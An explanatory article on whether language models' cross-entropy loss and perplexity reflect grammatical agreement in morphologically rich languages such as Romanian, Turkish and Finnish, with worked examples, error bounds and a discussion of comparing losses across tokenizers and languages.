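# Cross-entropy loss and grammatical competence in morphologically rich languages

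## What do cross-entropy loss and grammatical competence measure?

A language model assigns probabilities to text and can write by picking likely continuations, one piece at a time. Developers train these models to minimize cross-entropy loss, which measures how well a model predicts existing text, and largely use the same measure to compare them. Grammatical competence is command of the rules that determine which forms a language allows. Words change form much more in Romanian, Turkish, Finnish and Ukrainian than in English, and a writer of these languages has to get gender, number, case or person right in nearly every phrase. This makes them useful for testing whether low loss goes together with correct grammar.

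### Tokens, loss and perplexity

Before text reaches a model, a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which may be whole words or parts of words. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025), a standard textbook, describes the most common method, byte-pair encoding. It starts from single characters, finds the pair of neighbouring units that occurs most often in a large sample of text, merges them into a new unit, and repeats this tens of thousands of times. On the toy text "set new new renew reset renew", the first merges produce *ne* and then *new*, and two steps later *re* at the start of a word. This is an English prefix, but the procedure finds it only by counting how often units occur together.

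Frequent words end up as single tokens and rare ones as several. Since English dominates the training text, words in other languages are split into smaller pieces. In one of Jurafsky and Martin's examples, a 16-word Spanish recipe sentence becomes 33 tokens, while every word of its English translation stays whole. Nadăș, Dioșan and Pișcoran (2026) trained small Romanian models on machine-written fables. In *TF3-RO-50M*, they report that Romanian translations of English fables needed roughly 85% more tokens than the originals under a standard multilingual vocabulary, although they were only modestly longer in characters. These differences also make loss values harder to compare across tokenizers.

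At each position in a text, the model takes the tokens so far and gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary. These probabilities add up to 1. Cross-entropy in general compares two probability distributions, but here one of them is trivial: it puts 1 on the token that actually comes next and 0 on everything else. As a later chapter of the same textbook, *Large Language Models*, shows, every term of the sum except one then drops out, and the loss at that position is just the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token. For a text of n tokens w₁ … wₙ, the cross-entropy loss is the average:

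L = −(1/n) × [ln p(w₁) + ln p(w₂ | w₁) + … + ln p(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)]

The bar in p(w₂ | w₁) means "given", so the expression is the probability of the second token given the first. The unit of loss is the nat with natural logarithms and the bit with base-2 logarithms. Training adjusts the model's weights in small steps to lower the average loss. When predicting each token, the model receives the true preceding text, even where it would have predicted something different. This is called teacher forcing, and because of it the training loss always measures predictions made from existing text, not from the model's own output.

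Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, or equivalently the inverse of the whole text's probability, brought back to a per-token figure by taking the n-th root:

Perplexity = exp(L) = (1 / p(w₁ … wₙ))^(1/n)

This example assumes that the tokenizer splits the Romanian sentence *Fata este bună.* ("The girl is good.") into four tokens, including the full stop. The probabilities are invented to illustrate the arithmetic.

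| Token | Probability from the model | Loss in nats (−ln p) |
|---|---|---|
| Fata ("the girl") | 0.05 | 2.996 |
| este ("is") | 0.50 | 0.693 |
| bună ("good") | 0.20 | 1.609 |
| . | 0.80 | 0.223 |

The four losses add up to 5.521 nats, an average of 1.380 nats (1.99 bits) per token. The perplexity is exp(1.380), or about 3.98. It can also be calculated from the four probabilities, which multiply to 0.004. The inverse of that product is 250, and the fourth root of 250 is 3.98. On average, the model was about as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens. More than half of the total loss comes from the first word, where Romanian grammar offers very little help in predicting that the sentence will be about a girl.

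### Inflection, gender, case and agreement

Inflection is the systematic change of a word's form to add grammatical information such as tense, number or case. *Morphologically Aware Word-Level Translation* (2020) gives the English example of *run*, *runs*, *ran* and *running*, four forms of one word whose dictionary form, or lemma, is *run*. English is weakly inflected compared with most of the world's languages.

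Every Romanian noun has a gender, and an adjective must agree with its noun, which means matching it in gender and number. SubLearn's *Adjective Agreement Rules*, a page for learners, lists the forms: *băiat bun* ("good boy"), *fată bună* ("good girl"), *băieți buni* ("good boys"), *fete bune* ("good girls"). English uses *good* in all four. Romanian also has a large class of so-called neuter nouns. Croitor and Giurgea, in *On the So-Called Romanian “Neuter”*, describe them as taking masculine agreement in the singular and feminine agreement in the plural, so "good chair" is *scaun bun* but "good chairs" is *scaune bune*.

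Case marks the role of a noun in its sentence. In Romanian, *fata* is "the girl" as subject or object, while *fetei* means "of the girl" or "to the girl". The adjective changes too: "of the good girl" is *fetei bune*, where *bune* is also the feminine plural form. Romanian endings tend to mark several features at once. The *-ă* of *bună* marks both feminine and singular, and it can't be split into a part for each. Linguists call languages with such endings fusional.

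Turkish is agglutinative, meaning it strings suffixes together with fairly clean boundaries between them. *Ev* is "house", *ev-de* is "in the house" and *ev-ler-de* is "in the houses", with *-ler* marking the plural and *-de* the case. *A Word Grammar of Turkish with Morphophonemic Rules* shows with this noun that adding *-de* also changes the word's role in a sentence: *ev* can be a subject or a direct object, while *evde* is an adverb of place. Verbs can take much longer strings of suffixes. *Morphological Productivity in the Lexicon* gives a three-word Turkish sentence that takes nine words in English, "The clerks have not been informed of their duties". Its verb, *bil-dir-il-me-miş-ti*, consists of the root "know" followed by five suffixes, which mark causation, the passive, negation, aspect and tense.

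*On the Complexity and Typology of Inflectional Morphological Systems* (Cotterell, Kirov and colleagues, 2018) counts how many forms a word can take, using UniMorph, a database of inflected forms. The figure for Finnish verbs comes from *The SIGMORPHON 2020 Shared Task on Unsupervised Morphological Paradigm Completion* (Kann, Nicolai and colleagues, 2020), which used the same database.

| | English | Romanian | Turkish | Finnish |
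|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forms of a verb | 5 | 37 | 120 | 141 |
| Forms of a noun | 2 | 6 | 108 | 28 |

These counts depend heavily on how one defines a form. The figure of 28 for Finnish nouns covers only case and number. *Morphology complexity* cites a list of 2,253 forms of the single noun *kauppa* ("shop"), which the linguist Fred Karlsson generated in 1996. That total is much higher because it includes possessive endings and attached particles. Under any definition, though, English has the fewest forms of the languages compared.

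As a result, most forms are rare. Kann and colleagues took 100 verbs in each of several languages and searched a Bible translation for their forms. They found 127 of 500 forms in English but only 497 of 14,100 in Finnish, even though the Finnish text was almost three times as long. A modern training corpus is vastly bigger and will contain many more forms, but the rare forms of rare words stay rare. People and programs that write Finnish have to build some forms they have never seen.

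Difficulty also depends on how predictable the forms are, so the table does not rank languages by difficulty. Cotterell and colleagues measured predictability by training a neural network to predict all the forms of a word and using its cross-entropy on unseen words as a score for irregularity. This is the same quantity as above, applied to tables of forms instead of running text. Turkish nouns, which have 108 forms, scored 0.26, while Romanian nouns, which have six, scored 1.54, one of the highest values in the sample. No language in the study had both very large tables and very unpredictable ones, and a permutation test put the probability of such a clear pattern arising by chance below 5%. The label "morphologically rich" therefore covers two rather different problems: learning many forms that mostly follow rules, as in Turkish nouns, and learning a few forms, more of which have to be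 picked up word by word, as in Romanian nouns.

### Formal and functional competence

Whether a text is grammatical doesn't depend on whether what it says about the world is true. *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (Mahowald, Blank and colleagues, 2023) accordingly distinguishes two kinds of competence. Formal competence is knowledge of the rules and statistical regularities of a language. It includes knowing which strings could be words, how words combine, and why the verb is plural in "The dogs in my bedroom are asleep" even though the singular *bedroom* is closer to it than *dogs*. Functional competence is the ability to use language in the world, which draws on reasoning, factual knowledge, keeping track of a situation and social understanding.

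They base the split on evidence from the human brain. In brain scans, a network of areas responds when people read or produce sentences, but not when they do arithmetic or logic. People with global aphasia, who have lost nearly all language, can sometimes still play chess and solve sums. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) tests whether language models have a similar separation. Even if they don't, the distinction is useful for evaluation because it separates two kinds of failure. Mahowald and colleagues cite work on the English pattern "the better the syntax, the better the semantics", in which models are sensitive to the construction's correct form but have trouble with the inference it licenses.

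Formal competence includes sound patterns and word meanings as well as grammar. Grammatical competence is the part that concerns inflection, agreement and sentence structure.

Mahowald and colleagues argue that next-word prediction lets a model master formal competence, which includes grammar, but not necessarily functional competence. In their view, formal competence improves drastically with more training data, while functional competence improves less consistently. They cite a model trained on about as many words as a child might hear. On BLiMP, an English test made of minimal pairs (two sentences that differ in one element, only one of them grammatical), it chose the grammatical sentence in 86% of cases, compared with 89% for people. If this held for every language, grammar would be among the first things a model learns as its loss falls.

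But the claim is about English, or at most about languages with huge amounts of text. Mahowald and colleagues list the shortage of tests in other languages as a limitation and advise caution with languages that are typologically different from English. In *How Well Can BERT Learn the Grammar of an Agglutinative and Flexible-Order Language?*, Urbizu, Zulaika and colleagues (2024) start from the opposite expectation for Basque, that a more complex grammar is harder to learn during training. Basque verbs agree in number with their objects as well as their subjects, which allows a kind of error that an English test can't include. In "I have your car keys", for example, the correct verb is *dauzkat* because the keys are plural, and *daukat* is an error.

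### How a prediction score and a rule can part

Cross-entropy loss depends only on the probability the model gave to the token that came next, while a rule of grammar divides all possible tokens into allowed and forbidden ones. The same loss is therefore compatible with different levels of grammatical competence, as the worked example shows. The model gave *bună* a probability of 0.20, which is the probability that the next word is some form of the adjective "good" multiplied by the probability that, if so, the form is the feminine singular.

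Suppose one model gives all the forms of "good" a combined probability of 0.25 and puts 80% of that on the correct form, *bună*. Another gives them 0.40 and puts half of that on *bună*. Both models give *bună* a probability of 0.20, so both have a loss of 1.609 nats on this token. The second model's better guess at the content offsets its worse grammar. But if each model sampled the next word from its own probabilities, the first would produce a wrong form of the adjective 5% of the time and the second 20% of the time.

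The loss still depends partly on grammar. If the first model put all of its 0.25 on *bună*, its loss on the token would fall from 1.609 to 1.386. Better agreement lowers the loss when everything else stays equal, but it is an open question how often that happens and how much of the difference in loss between two real models comes from their grammar. In *MultiBLiMP 1.0*, a test of agreement in 101 languages, Jumelet, Weissweiler and colleagues (2025) make the related criticism that researchers often use perplexity, or scores on tasks such as translation and summarization, as a stand-in for formal competence in many languages, even though neither separates it from functional competence.

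A correct form can also be improbable, so low probability alone does not indicate an error. Turkish allows both *Oğlanlar yürüyorlar*, with a plural verb, and *Oğlanlar yürüyor*, with a singular one, for "The boys are walking". In grammatically annotated Turkish text, Jumelet and colleagues found the singular verb in 84% of cases where a plural subject came first. A model that predicts Turkish well should therefore give the plural verb a low probability, although it is correct.

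Researchers can measure grammar more directly with three families of methods. Agreement accuracy is the share of minimal pairs in which a model assigns a higher probability to the sentence with correct agreement. The grammatical error rate is the number of errors in text the model generates, per word or per opportunity for error. Coherence checks measure properties that span sentences, such as how evenly a story distributes mentions among its characters. In their work on Romanian, Nadăș and colleagues used methods from all three families alongside the loss, and found the errors with LanguageTool, a rule-based grammar checker.

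## How can an average over tokens hide grammatical errors?

The two models both gave *bună* a probability of 0.20 but differed in how often they would write the wrong ending, because a single token's probability can reflect both the choice of a word and the choice of its form. In a whole text, only some tokens determine whether an adjective agrees with its noun or a verb with its subject. The rest continue a name, start a clause or end a sentence, and in the average loss a small improvement on them can offset a large deterioration in agreement.

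### Splitting the loss

Let f be the share of a text's tokens that decide agreement, A the model's average loss on those tokens, and B its average loss on all the others. The overall loss is a weighted average of the two:

L = f × A + (1 − f) × B

When a token contains both a stem and an ending, as *bună* does, only the part of its loss that comes from choosing the form reflects agreement. For the model that put 80% on the correct form, that part is 0.223 of the token's 1.609 nats. The example below uses invented numbers and treats every ending as a separate token to keep the arithmetic simple.

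Suppose that 5% of tokens mark agreement, and that a model with an overall loss of 0.89 nats always gives the correct ending a probability of 0.98. A second model gives it only 0.80, so its loss on agreement tokens is eleven times as high, 0.223 nats instead of 0.020. But because only 5% of tokens are affected, the overall loss rises by just 0.05 × 0.203, or 0.010 nats, and perplexity goes from 2.44 to 2.46. Even this rise disappears if the second model's loss is 0.011 nats lower on each of the remaining tokens, which requires probabilities about 1% higher, for example 0.396 instead of 0.392.

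| | First model | Second model, after the gain elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct ending | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| Loss on agreement tokens (A) | 0.020 | 0.223 |
| Loss on other tokens (B) | 0.936 | 0.925 |
| Overall loss (L) | 0.890 | 0.890 |
| Wrong endings when sampling | 2% | 20% |
| Error-free sentences, with four agreement decisions each | 92% | 41% |

The last row multiplies the probability of a correct ending by itself four times. This assumes that one error doesn't make the next more likely, so it may underestimate errors in longer texts. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) reports that errors in longer texts increase along with the model's uncertainty.

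*Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (2026) reports validation losses of 3.132 nats for a model with 180 million parameters and 2.793 for one with 650 million. The difference of 0.339 nats is more than thirty times the 0.010 in the example, so anyone comparing models of different sizes could easily overlook a change of 0.010. The noise that quantization adds to a model's weights could also cancel out across tokens and leave the average unchanged.

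Keeping the token losses separate would show the difference between the two models. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) similarly notes that two models can have the same validation loss while their token losses differ in spread or skew. Its method therefore predicts how well a model will do on other tasks from about 256,000 individual token probabilities, where earlier methods used the average.

### The same loss, different errors

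The error rates in the table hold only if a program samples each ending from the model's probabilities. If it always takes the most probable token, which researchers call greedy decoding, neither model writes a single wrong ending, because even a probability of 0.80 for the correct ending is higher than that of any alternative. *Entropy Regularization* (2026) similarly notes that, for answers a program can check, two models may differ enormously in the probability they put on wrong answers and still produce identical text under greedy decoding. Many systems fall between these two cases and sample at a temperature below 1, which shifts probability towards the likelier tokens. At a temperature of 0.8, and with all the remaining probability on one wrong ending, the error rates in the example would be 0.8% and 15%.

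Even when the loss is averaged over agreement tokens alone, two models with the same loss can make different numbers of errors. An average of 0.223 nats can come from a model that gives every correct ending a probability of 0.80, or from one that gives 0.01 to about 4.4% of correct endings and 0.98 to the rest. The second model would make fewer errors when sampling (6% instead of 20%) but more under greedy decoding (4.4% instead of none).

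Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, worked out this relationship between confidence and accuracy for a simplified case. A model chooses between two answers, is right in a share a of cases, and always gives its chosen answer the same probability, 1 − γ. When it is wrong, the correct answer therefore has a probability of γ, and the loss is:

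L = −a × ln(1 − γ) − (1 − a) × ln γ

Models with different accuracy and confidence can have the same loss L. A model might pick the correct one of two endings 90% of the time with a confidence of 0.80. If its confidence rises to 0.99, it has to be right 92.3% of the time to keep the same loss. At 92% accuracy, it would make fewer errors than before but have a higher loss, because each mistake would have a loss of 4.6 nats instead of 1.6.

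The opposite can happen with underconfident models. A model with 95% accuracy and a confidence of only 0.60 has a loss of 0.531 nats. A model with a confidence of 0.80 reaches the same loss with an accuracy of just 78%. Under greedy decoding, the second model makes more than four times as many errors as the first (22% instead of 5%). Under sampling, it makes fewer (33% instead of 41%) because it puts more probability on the correct ending on average. The loss therefore does not track either error rate exactly.

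Real models vary in confidence from token to token, so these figures show what can happen but not how often. To find out, Veličković and colleagues trained a small model to say whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones, saving a copy every 100 training steps. On new strings of the lengths used in training, up to 16 digits, loss and accuracy had an almost perfect negative correlation (−0.94). On strings of 128 digits the correlation was positive, and the most accurate copy had one of the highest losses. This is a reason to trust the loss more as a measure of grammar on text that resembles the training data, although counting ones is very different from inflecting adjectives.

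The same paper also proves a theorem about averaging, for the task of copying a string of zeros and ones. The theorem covers decoder-only Transformers, the design behind most current language models, provided they meet a technical condition that the most common ways of encoding token positions satisfy. It also assumes greedy decoding and a lower limit on log-probabilities, so that no single token can have an infinite loss. If such a model correctly copies every opening stretch of some endless string, giving each correct digit a probability of at least 1 − γ, then for every sufficiently large length there is another string that the model copies wrongly with a loss at most slightly above −ln(1 − γ). If the model is certain of the first string, its loss on the wrongly copied one tends to zero as the length grows.

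The proof builds on an earlier result that changing one symbol of a long enough input barely changes these models' output probabilities. When one digit of a long string is flipped, the model still writes the original string and so gets one token wrong. Averaging divides that token's loss by the length of the string. A token with a probability of 0.001 has a loss of 6.9 nats, which adds 0.07 nats to the average over 100 tokens and 0.0007 over 10,000. Veličković and colleagues saw the predicted pattern in a small Transformer and, with more noise, in Google's Gemma 3 4B. As the strings grew, the models became less likely to copy a final "1" after a long run of zeros, while the loss moved closer to the loss for a string of only zeros.

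The theorem relies on a single mistake, whose effect on the average shrinks as the string grows. A model with weak agreement makes agreement errors at a steady rate, so a longer text does not dilute them. They can stay hidden in the average only if the model does better on other tokens, and there is a limit to how much better it can do.

### How small a loss guarantees good agreement

No model can predict a language perfectly, because speakers have choices. The entropy of the language, H, is the loss that would remain for an ideal predictor who knew the true probability of every continuation. A real model's loss is higher by an excess d:

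L = H + d

*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) gives this as an exact identity, in which d is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true probabilities and the model's. This divergence measures how far apart two distributions are. It is zero if they are identical and positive otherwise, so d is never negative.

The same holds at every position in a text, which means that the excess splits just as the loss does. If d_A is the average excess on agreement tokens and d_B the average on the others, then d = f × d_A + (1 − f) × d_B. Since neither part can be negative, f × d_A can't be larger than d, and d_A can't be larger than d/f. Where the preceding text leaves only one correct form, an ideal predictor has no uncertainty and the entire loss on that token is excess. For such tokens:

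A ≤ d/f

The geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gives to the correct forms is exp(−A), so it is at least exp(−d/f). With f = 5%, this lower bound is 0.82 for an excess d of 0.01 nats and 0.14 for an excess of 0.1 nats. The arithmetic mean is never below the geometric mean, so when sampling, the model would write at most 18% wrong endings with an excess of 0.01 and at most 86% with an excess of 0.1. If greedy decoding picks a wrong form, the correct form has a probability of at most one half and therefore a loss of at least 0.693 nats. At most 29% of greedily decoded endings can therefore be wrong with an excess of 0.01, while an excess of 0.1 gives no guarantee.

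This limits the example at the start. The second model's loss on endings accounts for 0.05 × 0.223, or 0.011 nats, of its excess. Both models have the same overall loss on the same text, so they have the same excess, which must be at least 0.011 nats. If the excess were smaller, the first model could not be bad enough at predicting other tokens for the second to make up for its greater loss on endings.

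Loss is harder to interpret where a language allows several forms, as Turkish does for verbs after plural subjects. If writers use the singular 84% of the time and the plural otherwise, an ideal predictor has an average loss of 0.44 nats at these verbs, even though it puts no probability on wrong forms. That is about twice the loss of the model that gets a fifth of its endings wrong where only one is right. The limit on sampled errors still holds, because any probability a model puts on wrong forms adds to its excess loss. Errors in the text itself are a bigger problem for this limit, since an ideal predictor would reproduce them as often as people make them.

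### Why the excess is unknown

Calculating d requires H, which depends on the true probabilities of the language, and nobody has those. *Using Prosody to Predict Syntactic Structure* (2026) describes the usual workaround, which is to measure a model's cross-entropy on samples and use it as an upper bound on the entropy. But guaranteeing good agreement requires a lower bound, because the excess is small only if H is close to the loss, and an upper bound on H can't establish that.

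Researchers can measure the difference in loss between two models. *Hacking Generative Perplexity* (2026) points out that H is the same for all models tested on the same data with the same tokenizer, so any difference in their losses is a difference in excess. But this difference gives only the minimum excess of the worse model. For the model with 180 million parameters mentioned above, that minimum is 0.339 nats. If 5% of its test tokens decided agreement, the bound could guarantee a geometric mean of 0.001 at best, which is useless. The model's agreement may still be excellent, because the excess need not come from the endings.

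One can also try to estimate H by extrapolation. In the procedure from *A First-Principles Theory of Slow Thinking and Active Perception* (2026), one measures the loss of models of several sizes m, fits the curve k × m^(−α) + h, and takes h, the predicted loss of an infinitely large model, as the entropy. This assumes that the excess loss vanishes as models grow. If some of it remains at any size, h is too high and the estimate of d is too low, which makes agreement look more reliable than it is. This is quite possible when training data are limited, because extra parameters then barely reduce the loss under the scaling law in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*.

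The curve may also be wrong. Yan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?*, note that at very large scales the loss falls more slowly than the power law predicts. They split cross-entropy into three components and find that only one follows a power law. To distinguish an excess of 0.01 nats from one of 0.1, we would need an estimate of H accurate to a few hundredths of a nat, and an extrapolation with these weaknesses is unlikely to provide it.

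Another method uses human readers. In 1951, Claude Shannon had a person guess the letters of a text they had not read. *Know Your Limits* (2025) adapts this method to language models, but human guessers are also imperfect predictors.

H also depends on how much text the predictor gets. *Explaining Context Length Scaling and Bounds for Language Models* (2025) therefore compares a model with an ideal predictor limited to the same number of preceding tokens. In long-distance agreement, the noun may lie outside the context. Even the ideal predictor then has to guess the adjective's gender, so some of the loss on the ending is not excess.

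### Estimating the loss from held-out text

L is also an estimate. Researchers compute it on held-out text, which the model did not see in training, and take the result as the expected loss on all text of that kind. *A Theoretical Framework for Statistical Evaluability of Generative Models* (Aiyer, Mansour and colleagues, 2026) examines whether this is justified. It proves that, for the Kullback–Leibler divergence and so for d, no procedure can reliably pick the better of two models, even up to a constant factor and a small margin, if the number of sampled documents has to suffice for every pair of models and every true distribution. That number may depend on the precision required.

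Their proof uses two models that agree about nearly all text but assign opposite probabilities to two very rare documents. The first model assigns one of them a probability of one in a million and the other a probability near zero, and the second model does the reverse. A test set of 10,000 documents has a 99% chance of containing neither, in which case the models look identical. Yet if one model is exactly right, the other's excess loss can be made arbitrarily large by lowering the probability it assigns to the document it rates as nearly impossible.

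The result describes an extreme worst case. To produce an excess of one nat per document with these numbers, a model would have to lose a million nats on a single document. Real models have limited numerical precision, and if the loss per token has a ceiling, ordinary statistics applies again. With a ceiling of 20 nats, Hoeffding's inequality requires about 7.4 million independent tokens to determine the loss to within 0.01 nats with 95% confidence. Tokens from the same document are not independent, so the real number is larger, but a big test set can contain that many. Aiyer and colleagues also show that perplexity can rank models by another measure of distance if at least one of them is already close to the truth. Still, the difficulty affects practice. *CELEUS* (2026), a method for evaluating models with few labelled examples, has no natural ceiling to use for cross-entropy, so it uses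 the largest loss observed. Its error estimates held up in the experiments, but the paper does not claim the formal guarantee for this loss.

Aiyer and colleagues also point out that held-out text never contains sentences that are impossible in the language, so the loss calculation never uses the probabilities that a model gives them. When a model gives a correct form less than all of the probability, the loss is the same whether the rest went to a wrong ending or to another good word.

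Counting errors directly is statistically much easier. Aiyer and colleagues prove that researchers can estimate the average of any test with a limited range of results to any precision. A check that returns 1 for a wrong ending and 0 for a correct one is such a test. By the same inequality, about 740 independent agreement decisions are enough to estimate an error rate to within five percentage points with 95% confidence. That would easily distinguish the 2% and 20% error rates in the example, if the check recognizes errors correctly.

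### Does rich morphology widen the gap?

A language with more agreement has a larger f, which gives grammar more weight in the loss and gives a writer more opportunities for error. There seem to be no published measurements of f for any language, so the three shares in this table are assumptions. The last four columns follow from the bound A ≤ d/f. The error counts apply to a model that samples continuations of error-free text.

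| Share f | Rise in loss if the correct ending falls from 0.98 to 0.80 | Guaranteed geometric mean, d = 0.01 | Guaranteed geometric mean, d = 0.1 | Most errors per 100 tokens, d = 0.01 | Most errors per 100 tokens, d = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.004 nats | 0.61 | 0.007 | 0.8 | 2.0 |
| 5% | 0.010 nats | 0.82 | 0.14 | 0.9 | 4.3 |
| 20% | 0.041 nats | 0.95 | 0.61 | 1.0 | 7.9 |

When a larger share f of tokens involves agreement, the loss is a better guide to how well the model handles each agreement decision. The same deterioration per decision raises the loss ten times as much when f is 20% as when it is 2%, and the guarantee for the average ending is much stronger. Readers, however, notice errors per page. If the excess loss d is small, the maximum number of errors it allows per 100 tokens hardly depends on f. If d is larger, that maximum rises with f, though the number of errors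 per token can never exceed d. Rich morphology therefore doesn't by arithmetic alone allow more errors if the model is very good, but a mediocre model can make more errors at the same excess.

The bound guarantees less for rare forms, of which Finnish verbs have a great many, because it covers only the average loss. It can be applied to any group of tokens by replacing f with that group's share, but it weakens as the share shrinks. Suppose a form occurs once in 10,000 tokens, and a model gives it a probability of 0.50 where 0.98 would be possible. This raises the overall loss by only 0.00007 nats, so correcting it would barely reduce the training loss. With an excess of 0.01 nats, the bound guarantees practically nothing for this form.

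How badly a model predicts rare words depends on how much it can apply from more common ones. *Distribution Estimation with Side Information* (2026), a mathematical study of estimating word probabilities, shows that estimates are generally better when they use information about similar words as well as counts. Regular endings, such as those of Turkish nouns, should help in the same way, while the less predictable endings of Romanian nouns should help much less.

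## Can loss values be compared across languages and tokenizers?

The losses discussed so far are averages per token, and two tokenizers rarely divide a text into the same number of tokens. One model can therefore have a lower loss than another without predicting the text any better. Differences in spelling, encoding and content further distort comparisons between languages. These differences have complicated a long dispute over whether inflected languages are harder to predict.

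### One text, two perplexities

Nadăș and colleagues built two tokenizers from the same Romanian fables, each with a vocabulary of about 32,000 units. One uses byte-pair encoding, and the other uses the Unigram method, which starts with more candidate units than it needs and discards those that contribute least to the probability of the training text. The byte-pair tokenizer averaged 304.89 tokens per text and the Unigram tokenizer 340.35. The paper gives these as counts per sentence, but they probably refer to whole fables, since even the shortest text has 227 tokens.

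Suppose two models, one with each tokenizer, assign the same probability to a fable of average length, and the negative logarithm of that probability is 300 nats. For the last row, suppose also that the fable is 1,500 bytes long.

| | Byte-pair encoding | Unigram |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 304.89 | 340.35 |
| Total loss | 300 nats | 300 nats |
| Loss per token | 0.984 nats | 0.881 nats |
| Perplexity | 2.675 | 2.414 |
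| Bits per byte | 0.289 | 0.289 |

The model with the Unigram tokenizer appears better only because its 300 nats are spread over 12% more tokens. The total is realistic, because the model that Nadăș and colleagues trained with this tokenizer ended at about 0.89 nats per token, or 303 nats for 340 tokens. Bigger differences in token count distort the loss more. The Romanian translations that needed 85% more tokens than their English originals would have a 46% lower loss per token at the same total probability.

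The limit on agreement errors from the previous section, A ≤ d/f, does not depend on the tokenizer, provided that d and f come from the same one. Both are totals divided by the number of tokens, which therefore cancels out. If the total excess loss on the fable is 3 nats and agreement determines 60 of its endings, the average loss on those endings is at most 3/60, or 0.05 nats, with either tokenizer. (Where an ending spans several tokens, its loss is the sum of theirs.)

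### What bits per byte repairs

Bits per byte is the total negative log-probability of a text in bits, divided by the text's length in bytes. The bytes are those of UTF-8, the standard encoding for text on computers. *Byte Language Models* (2026) gives the conversion from the loss per token, L, in nats:

Bits per byte = (number of tokens / number of bytes) × (L / ln 2)

A higher token count lowers L but raises the first factor by the same proportion, so both models in the table get 0.289.

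This correction can reverse a ranking. *Evaluating Dedicated Monolingual and Joint Multilingual Causal Models for Dravidian Languages* (2026) compares one multilingual model for four languages of southern India with a separate model for each language. In Telugu, the multilingual model had lower perplexity (39.70 against 42.34) but higher bits per byte (0.409 against 0.373). These figures imply that its tokens averaged about 13 bytes and those of the Telugu model about 14.5, so the multilingual model made more predictions for the same text, and each was easier on average. The single-language models had lower bits per byte in all four languages.

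Bits-per-byte values depend on how they are calculated. *Universal Byte-Level Encoding* (2026) counts the bytes in the raw text, not in the tokenizer's encoding, and excludes the loss on tokens that represent no text, such as the end-of-text marker. Some papers use the name for a different quantity. *TokSuite* (2025), a study of tokenizer choice, describes bits per byte as the cross-entropy divided by the base-2 logarithm of the vocabulary size, which does not involve a byte count.

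*Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (2026) lists as a myth the claim, made in many papers, that bits per byte is independent of the tokenizer. Some dependence is desirable, since a tokenizer can help or hinder a model's learning and the measure should reflect that. But some also comes from how researchers usually calculate the total number of bits. Most strings can be divided into tokens in several ways, and a model gives some probability to each. The string's true probability is the sum over all divisions, but researchers usually count only the division that the tokenizer produces, as Mielke, Cotterell and colleagues (2019) note of their own work in *What Kind of Language Is Hard to Language-Model?*. This makes the number of bits somewhat too high, by an amount that may differ between tokenizers.

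### What remains different between languages

Bits per character divides a text's total loss by its number of characters. For a single text, this works as well as dividing by bytes, but between languages it gives lower values to longer spellings. *Are All Languages Equally Hard to Language-Model?* (Cotterell, Mielke and colleagues, 2018) shows this with the word for a coup, which is *puč* in Czech and *Putsch* in German. If a model gives each word a probability of 1/64, the loss is 6 bits for both, or 2 bits per character in Czech and 1 in German. Dividing by bytes reduces this difference but doesn't remove it. Because *č* takes two bytes in UTF-8, the loss is 1.5 bits per byte for the Czech word and still 1 for the German one.

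Byte counts also distort comparisons between scripts. English letters take one byte each, Arabic letters two and Chinese characters three. In Devanagari, the script of Hindi, a written unit can combine a consonant with several signs of three bytes each. *Apples to Apples?* (2026) calls the resulting difference in length a byte premium and notes that it automatically lowers bits per byte. If a language needs twice as many bytes as English for the same content, and a model assigns the content the same probability in both, bits per byte will be half as high in that language as in English.

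One remedy is to compare the total number of bits on translations of the same text. *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) uses bits per byte within each language and bits per sentence on translated text between languages, calling the latter "arguably a fairer comparison".

Translations still differ in content. "I am tired" is *Sunt obosit* in Romanian if a man says it and *Sunt obosită* if a woman does. If the context gives no clue to the speaker's gender, even an ideal predictor needs up to one bit more for the Romanian sentence, because it specifies that gender. The choice of translation can also change which model looks better. *Confounding Factors in Relating Model Performance to Morphology* (Poelman, Bauwens and de Lhoneux, 2025) gives an invented example in which a Spanish model has a perplexity of 20 on a question about playing chess.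 An English model has 22 on "Do you know how to play chess" and 18 on "Can you play chess", both of which are valid translations.

### Are inflected languages harder to predict?

Cotterell and colleagues used the proceedings of the European Parliament, which contain the same speeches in 21 languages. They divided the total bits for each language by the number of characters in the English version, so that all languages had the same denominator. French seemed easier than English in bits per character of its own text (0.78 against 0.85), but it was harder in bits per English character (0.92 against 0.85). These figures come from an LSTM, a type of neural network common before the Transformer, which predicted the text one character at a time.

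Languages with more inflectional categories tended to have higher loss, with a rank correlation of 0.59. The researchers then replaced every word with its dictionary form and trained new models. The correlation disappeared (−0.13, not statistically significant).

| | English | Romanian | Finnish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflectional categories | 6 | 60 | 198 |
| Bits per English character, normal text | 0.85 | 0.90 | 1.05 |
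| Bits per English character, dictionary forms | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.79 |

Removing inflection lowered the loss by about 2% in English, 7% in Romanian and 25% in Finnish. These figures show roughly how much inflection contributes to the loss, but agreement is only part of inflection. Endings also carry content such as tense and number, and they help a model predict later words. Cotterell and colleagues left open whether the loss is higher because inflected text contains more information or because the models failed to predict endings that the context determines, and only the second would be a weakness in grammar.

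A year later, much of the same team failed to reproduce the result. Mielke and colleagues added 106 Bible translations in 62 languages, bringing the total to 69 languages. Their statistical model treats the bits needed for a verse as the product of the verse's information content, the language's difficulty and random noise, and estimates all three together. On the parliamentary texts, the correlation between difficulty and inflectional categories was only about 0.1. Finnish, an outlier in the first study, had become much easier, presumably because the new models were better tuned. Lithuanian, which is heavily inflected, was among the easiest languages, along with English. German and Hungarian were the hardest.

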